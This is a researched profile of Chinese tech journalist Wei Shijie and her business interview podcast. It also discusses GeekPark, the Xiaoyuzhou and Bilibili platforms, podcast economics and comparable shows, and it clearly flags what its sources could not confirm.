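# Wei Shijie (卫诗婕): from GeekPark journalist to host of 商业漫谈Jane's talk

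## Reporting at GeekPark and the move to independent work

Wei Shijie (卫诗婕) is apparently a Chinese technology and business journalist who reported for GeekPark (极客公园), a Chinese technology media company, before going independent and founding 商业漫谈Jane's talk, an interview show whose Chinese title means roughly "casual talk about business". The show apparently runs on the podcast app Xiaoyuzhou (小宇宙) and the video platform Bilibili (哔哩哔哩). The search found no signed article, staff listing or interview to confirm any of this, but it did not reach GeekPark's own site, so such records may well exist. It is not known what Wei's job title and subjects were at GeekPark, who any earlier employers were, when and why Wei left, or whether the show began before or after the departure.

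There is much more to go on for the company and the two platforms.

### GeekPark

Zhang Peng is GeekPark's founder and president. His World Economic Forum profile includes the promotional claim that GeekPark was the first organisation to bring the "geek concept" to China, and describes the business as an online community and offline events for "geeks and innovators". Zhang has studied how companies such as Microsoft, Apple, Baidu and Sina developed, and has consulted and lectured for other firms on internet products. So he works with the kind of company that GeekPark's reporters cover, and the outlet's intended readers seem to include people who build technology as well as people who follow it.

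GeekPark also employs reporters in the ordinary sense. Telum Media, which tracks journalists' moves across Asia and the Pacific, reported in *Li Shiyun joins GeekPark (Beijing)* that Li had joined as a senior reporter covering technology and business. Li was previously a reporter at LatePost, a Chinese business publication, after internships that included one at the financial news outlet Caixin. The hire suggests that GeekPark recruits from the business press, though a single case is thin evidence.

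A recent example of its work is 极客公园's *对话小宇宙 kyth* (2026), an interview with Xiaoyuzhou's chief executive, who goes by Kyth, published on 15 September 2026. A short introduction describes the state of the podcast business with figures, and an edited transcript follows. The interviewer asks business questions, including whether the company's limits on AI-made content will hold if public taste changes, what the next stage of the product is, and how many creators earn money. Some of the answers are evasive. When asked whether the user growth of about 50% in 2024 had continued, Kyth replied that growth was steady and pointed to an awards event early each year at which the company releases its data. GeekPark printed this answer without a follow-up question.

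The Sina news portal republished the interview under GeekPark's name, with no reporter's byline. If Sina credits other GeekPark articles the same way, searching republished copies for a reporter's byline will miss much of that reporter's work.

### Xiaoyuzhou and Bilibili

Xiaoyuzhou launched in 2020. The idea for it came from one of the interest-based user groups on Jike (即刻), an online community that the app's parent company ran. The fullest account of its origin, *小宇宙* in the podcasting newsletter enrichpodwave, condenses an interview that Kyth gave to the podcast 高能量. NotebookLM, Google's AI tool for summarising documents, generated the text and a person then edited it, so it is a fair guide to Kyth's story but not to his exact words.

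From 2018, the team noticed that a Jike group called "listening to podcasts together" kept getting busier. Starting in August 2019, they spent a month or two talking to podcast hosts and keen listeners, who complained that good new shows were hard to find and that people had nowhere to discuss an episode after spending an hour or two on it.

The first version of the app addressed both. Editors recommended episodes, partly because there were few good shows at the time and partly to set a tone. Listeners could comment on a particular moment in an episode and jump to a passage by tapping a time in the accompanying show notes. The company did not have to persuade anyone to supply programmes, because podcasts circulate through RSS, an open feed format that lets any app list any show. The company recruited its first users by giving invitation codes to hosts, who passed them on to their most devoted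 listeners.

Xiaoyuzhou puts discussion under each programme instead of in a single public forum. This design choice is important for someone running a show alone, because it lets the host build up a small forum of their own. Kyth argues that it also keeps people with clashing views apart. The company still has a large say in who gets heard. Li Mengying (2025), in *对话的力量*, a report on Chinese podcasting from Fudan University and Xiaoyuzhou itself, treats the editors' picks as a matter of power as well as curation.

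Kyth never expected the app to grow very fast, because he thinks recommending a two-hour recording to a friend is a bit of an imposition and a show needs years of work from its host. In the early days the company did not court big names either, partly on principle and partly because it was too small to tell anyone what to do. He judges progress by whether the most substantial discussion in a field has moved to podcasts. In business, he points to Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, who appeared on 高能量, and to the founders of the electric-car companies NIO, XPeng and Li Auto, who later gave podcast interviews. In AI, he says, nearly every important founder now uses podcasts for long discussions. Kyth has an obvious interest in saying so, and "nearly every" is hard to check. The car founders, though, are specific examples of company heads giving podcasts the sort of long interview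 that GeekPark publishes as text.

Much of the new podcast content is also about AI. According to a trend report that Xiaoyuzhou released at a Shanghai event in late August 2026, the number of people making AI-related content on the app rose 187% in 2025, and the number of AI-related shows rose 239%. In academic research, Li had already chosen AI as one of three case studies, alongside the American election and a Chinese reality show about couples.

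Bilibili has backed the same kind of programme in video form. In the year before GeekPark interviewed Kyth, it committed a billion yuan's worth of promotion on its platform to video podcasts. Celebrities such as the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao and the television interviewer Lu Yu entered the market with conversations lasting hours, and short clips from long talks began to reach trending lists. A host without a famous name benefits because more people come across the format and more advertisers will pay for it, but attention tends to go to people who are already well known.

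Xiaoyuzhou's position on video, or at least its emphasis, has changed. In the interview that enrichpodwave condensed, which seems to be the earlier of the two, Kyth said that a video podcast follows the logic of video and has to compete for viewers' attention with everything else on a video site. He thought audio was fairer because many good talkers are not suited to being on camera. By September 2026 the app was testing video podcasts. Kyth told GeekPark that the company had planned this long before, and that video would be an option for moments when a listener wants to see a face. He said from memory, without giving a source, that about two-thirds of American video-podcast viewing is really background listening.

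### The economics of an independent show

According to GeekPark, the number of brands working with Xiaoyuzhou rose 422% in 2025, its commercial revenue rose 760%, and the number of podcasts earning money rose 356%. These percentages come without starting figures, so the totals may still be small, and they don't show whether a reporter could live on podcasting. Kyth described the state of the business as all right and acknowledged that many hosts still earn less than they had hoped.

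The money comes from advertisers and listeners. Brands can sponsor an existing show or pay for one of their own, and the app runs a service that matches them with hosts. Listeners can tip, or buy paid episodes and subscriptions. Kyth said sales of paid content were growing by more than 50% a year, and the brand side was growing faster. He gave 梵高MoneyTalk as a healthy example. It has offered a year-long subscription two years running, at a price he called not low, and has kept a steady base of subscribers.

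He has also thought about why hosts give up. The enrichpodwave digest lists disappointing income, an audience that grows too slowly, and getting too busy. Being too busy is probably a bigger problem for a solo host than for a company, where someone else can edit the recordings.

Kyth gives one example of a reporter who succeeded in podcasting. The host of 西西弗高速, a show that took off in 2025, previously did in-depth reporting in print. Kyth's explanation is that some of the desire for such reporting, among both those who produce it and their audience, has moved to podcasts. The example is encouraging, but Kyth heads the platform and chose a success, and we can't tell from it how many other reporters started shows that didn't catch on.

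Kyth told GeekPark that a host's value lies in a consistent point of view, and he used the film *Oppenheimer* as an example. Five podcasters might give the film five different scores, and a listener could enjoy all five episodes, because each host commits to one verdict and has to stand by it. An AI system that produced five episodes with five different scores would waste the listener's time. It can produce another version effortlessly and has no reputation to lose, so no version deserves more attention than the rest. Xiaoyuzhou already limits how widely it distributes mass-produced AI content, though Kyth conceded that if someone used AI to make something listeners loved, it would succeed anyway.

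The argument fits a reviewer better than an interviewer. On an interview show, the guest does most of the talking, and the host's judgement shows mainly in the choice of guests and follow-up questions. Kyth's other example, the American podcaster Joe Rogan, is closer to this case. Listeners come to Rogan to meet all sorts of people through one person's way of seeing the world, and he has been building that reliance since 2009. A reporter who leaves an outlet would have to start building it under their own name, and if GeekPark's other articles go out on Sina as the Kyth interview did, many readers will never have seen that name.

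## Founding the show, interviewing founders and turning toward AI

The clearest account of Wei's career is in wiwi's *从深度报道到长访谈*, an essay about journalists who have taken up podcasting. The technology news outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) published it on 23 June 2026. According to wiwi, Wei investigated social issues, wrote features and served as editor-in-chief of an unnamed technology outlet, and she now draws on that experience in her technology and business interview show. If the outlet was GeekPark, which would fit, Wei was more senior there than the word "reporter" suggests.

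The essay calls her show 漫谈 Light the Star, not 商业漫谈Jane's talk. Both titles contain 漫谈 ("casual talk"), so the most likely explanation is that she renamed the show, though she may have run two. Old episodes may be listed under either name.

The search found no page belonging to the show under either name, so its launch date, first guest, producer, episode length, schedule and audience size remain unknown, as does whether audio and video began together. The search also found no episode list, founder interviews or statement by Wei about AGI. Without an episode list, guests from AI companies cannot be counted by year.

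### Why a journalist would choose podcasting

The essay suggests why someone with Wei's background would start such a show. It groups her with two other journalists, Cheng Manqi (程曼祺), who hosts 晚点聊 LateTalk for LatePost, and Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), who hosts 张小珺商业访谈录.

Like Kyth, wiwi begins by observing that AI can easily produce ordinary content, now including even the list of questions for an interview. AI is much worse at sitting across from a founder, noticing when the founder is dodging, and pressing for the facts. Interviewing has therefore become more valuable relative to writing up the interview, and journalists who are good at it have a reason to do it where the audience can hear.

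To explain the choice of podcasting, wiwi compares it with other kinds of interview. On video, the camera, lights and make-up remind everyone that people are watching, so guests control their expressions and try to say things that will work as clips. Guests answer more frankly at a private round table, but the public doesn't hear those answers, so they do little for the host's public reputation. A written article reaches the public, but editing hides details such as where the guest hesitated or which follow-up question changed the answer. A long audio interview is public and keeps more of these details.

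This seems right about written interviews but is less convincing about audio, because podcasters edit too and listeners usually can't hear the cuts. It also fits Wei less well if her show does have a video version on Bilibili. In that case there are cameras in the room, and whatever she gains from the format comes more from the length of the conversation than from the absence of pictures.

Play counts in Xu Junhao's *播客探路，看上去很美*, an article on the podcast business published on 8 June 2026, support the case for having a video version. In May 2026, audio episodes about AI from several well-known podcasts each drew tens to hundreds of thousands of plays on Xiaoyuzhou. On Bilibili, the 90-minute first episode of 硅基聊天室 reached 1.65 million plays, and an episode of the current-affairs show 岛岛连线 passed 1.2 million. These are hand-picked hits, and the two platforms may count plays differently, so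 the gap for an ordinary interview show could be far smaller.

硅基聊天室 also complicates wiwi's main argument. Its promoters bill it as the first video podcast in which robots talk with humans. It shows that people will click on a long conversation without a human journalist hosting, though much of its audience may have come for the novelty, and a popular robot host is not necessarily a good interviewer. Wei's advantage would have to come from asking better questions, and from founders being willing to answer them.

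wiwi argues that people still have time for long recordings, citing Edison Research's 2025 finding that 40% of Americans aged 12 and over had consumed a podcast in the past week. In the essay, wiwi concedes that this doesn't make podcasting a mass medium in China.

### The independent author as a small company

In the essay, the three journalists represent different business models. LateTalk extends a newsroom. LatePost's reporters already follow the companies, so the host can rely on them for guests, subjects and background. Zhang's show is a studio built around very long interviews. Wei is the example of an independent author turning into a company.

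The argument about Wei starts from the difficulty of making a living by writing. Independent writers used to build a following through public accounts, which are newsletter-like pages in the messaging app WeChat. But readers now have too many articles to choose from and quickly forget each one, so writers have to keep publishing to stay visible. A podcast spreads more slowly, but regular listeners get to know the host. Over many hours, they also learn whether she understands an industry or has only read about it, which wiwi thinks is hard to hide for long.

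A host can turn one recorded conversation into video clips and written pieces, and the show's audience can support a members' community, live events, brand partnerships and paid courses or advice. Interviewing founders regularly is also commercially useful because the host gets to know many of them.

The plan is plausible, but the passage on Wei describes what such an author could build and names no sponsor, event or product of hers. It also leaves out a conflict of interest, since the founders a host interviews can easily be the same people who might sponsor her or hire her for advice. wiwi values the interviewer for pressing guests who dodge, and that gets harder when the guest's company is a possible client. A newsroom has the same problem with its advertisers but can assign advertising and interviewing to different people, while someone working alone would have to hire staff or turn down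 some of the money.

### The turn toward AI

The evidence that Wei's show moved toward AI is thin and indirect. When wiwi lists subjects that suit long conversations, the passages on LateTalk and Zhang's show include AI, computing power, competition between large-model companies, and investment. The passages on Wei mention only technology and business. The shows may really differ, or the essay may just divide up its examples that way.

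Xu names five podcasts that released AI episodes in May 2026: 知行小酒馆, 硅谷101, 晚点聊LateTalk, 张小珺商业访谈录 and 42章经. Wei's show isn't among them, but Xu gives the five only as examples, so Wei may well have released an AI episode that month too.

The show has probably turned toward AI to some degree, since it would be hard to interview Chinese technology founders in 2026 without covering it. But if founders moved into AI and Wei kept inviting the same sort of guest, the share of AI episodes would rise without any decision on her part. Determining whether she chose the change would require the episode list and preferably her own explanation of how she picks guests.

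### Comparison with 张小珺商业访谈录

Zhang's show is much better documented. Pod Engine's directory page for the podcast, *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, dates the first episode to 29 April 2022 and lists 161 episodes up to 21 October 2026. The page lists the show as weekly, but those figures average about one episode every ten days. According to the show's own description, episodes are conversations of two to seven hours about AI, the technology giants, venture capital and well-known people.

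Zhang is also a business journalist. According to her show's description, she has won 13 journalism awards, including prizes from the Society of Publishers in Asia every year from 2022 to 2024. She founded the studio that produces the show, 语言即世界工作室. This makes wiwi's distinction between the two women less clear, since Zhang too is an author who has built a company around her interviews.

Some of her AI coverage is highly technical. StationLM's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, a page of machine-generated analysis covering only three episodes, lists topics including the design of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, and ways to make those models respond faster. Other episodes are about money and people. In one that StationLM summarises, Zheng Qingsheng, a partner at Sequoia China, reviews more than 20 years of Chinese venture capital and discusses his firm's investments in the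 AI companies Moonshot and MiniMax.

The most recent episode listed on Pod Engine is a conversation with Qian Cheng of the robot-vacuum maker Ecovacs about fathers and sons, inheriting a family business, and robots. Whether it counts as an AI interview depends on how the term is defined. Including every guest whose company uses AI would cover most of the technology industry, so a count of Wei's AI interviews would be more informative if it included only guests whose companies mainly build or sell AI systems.
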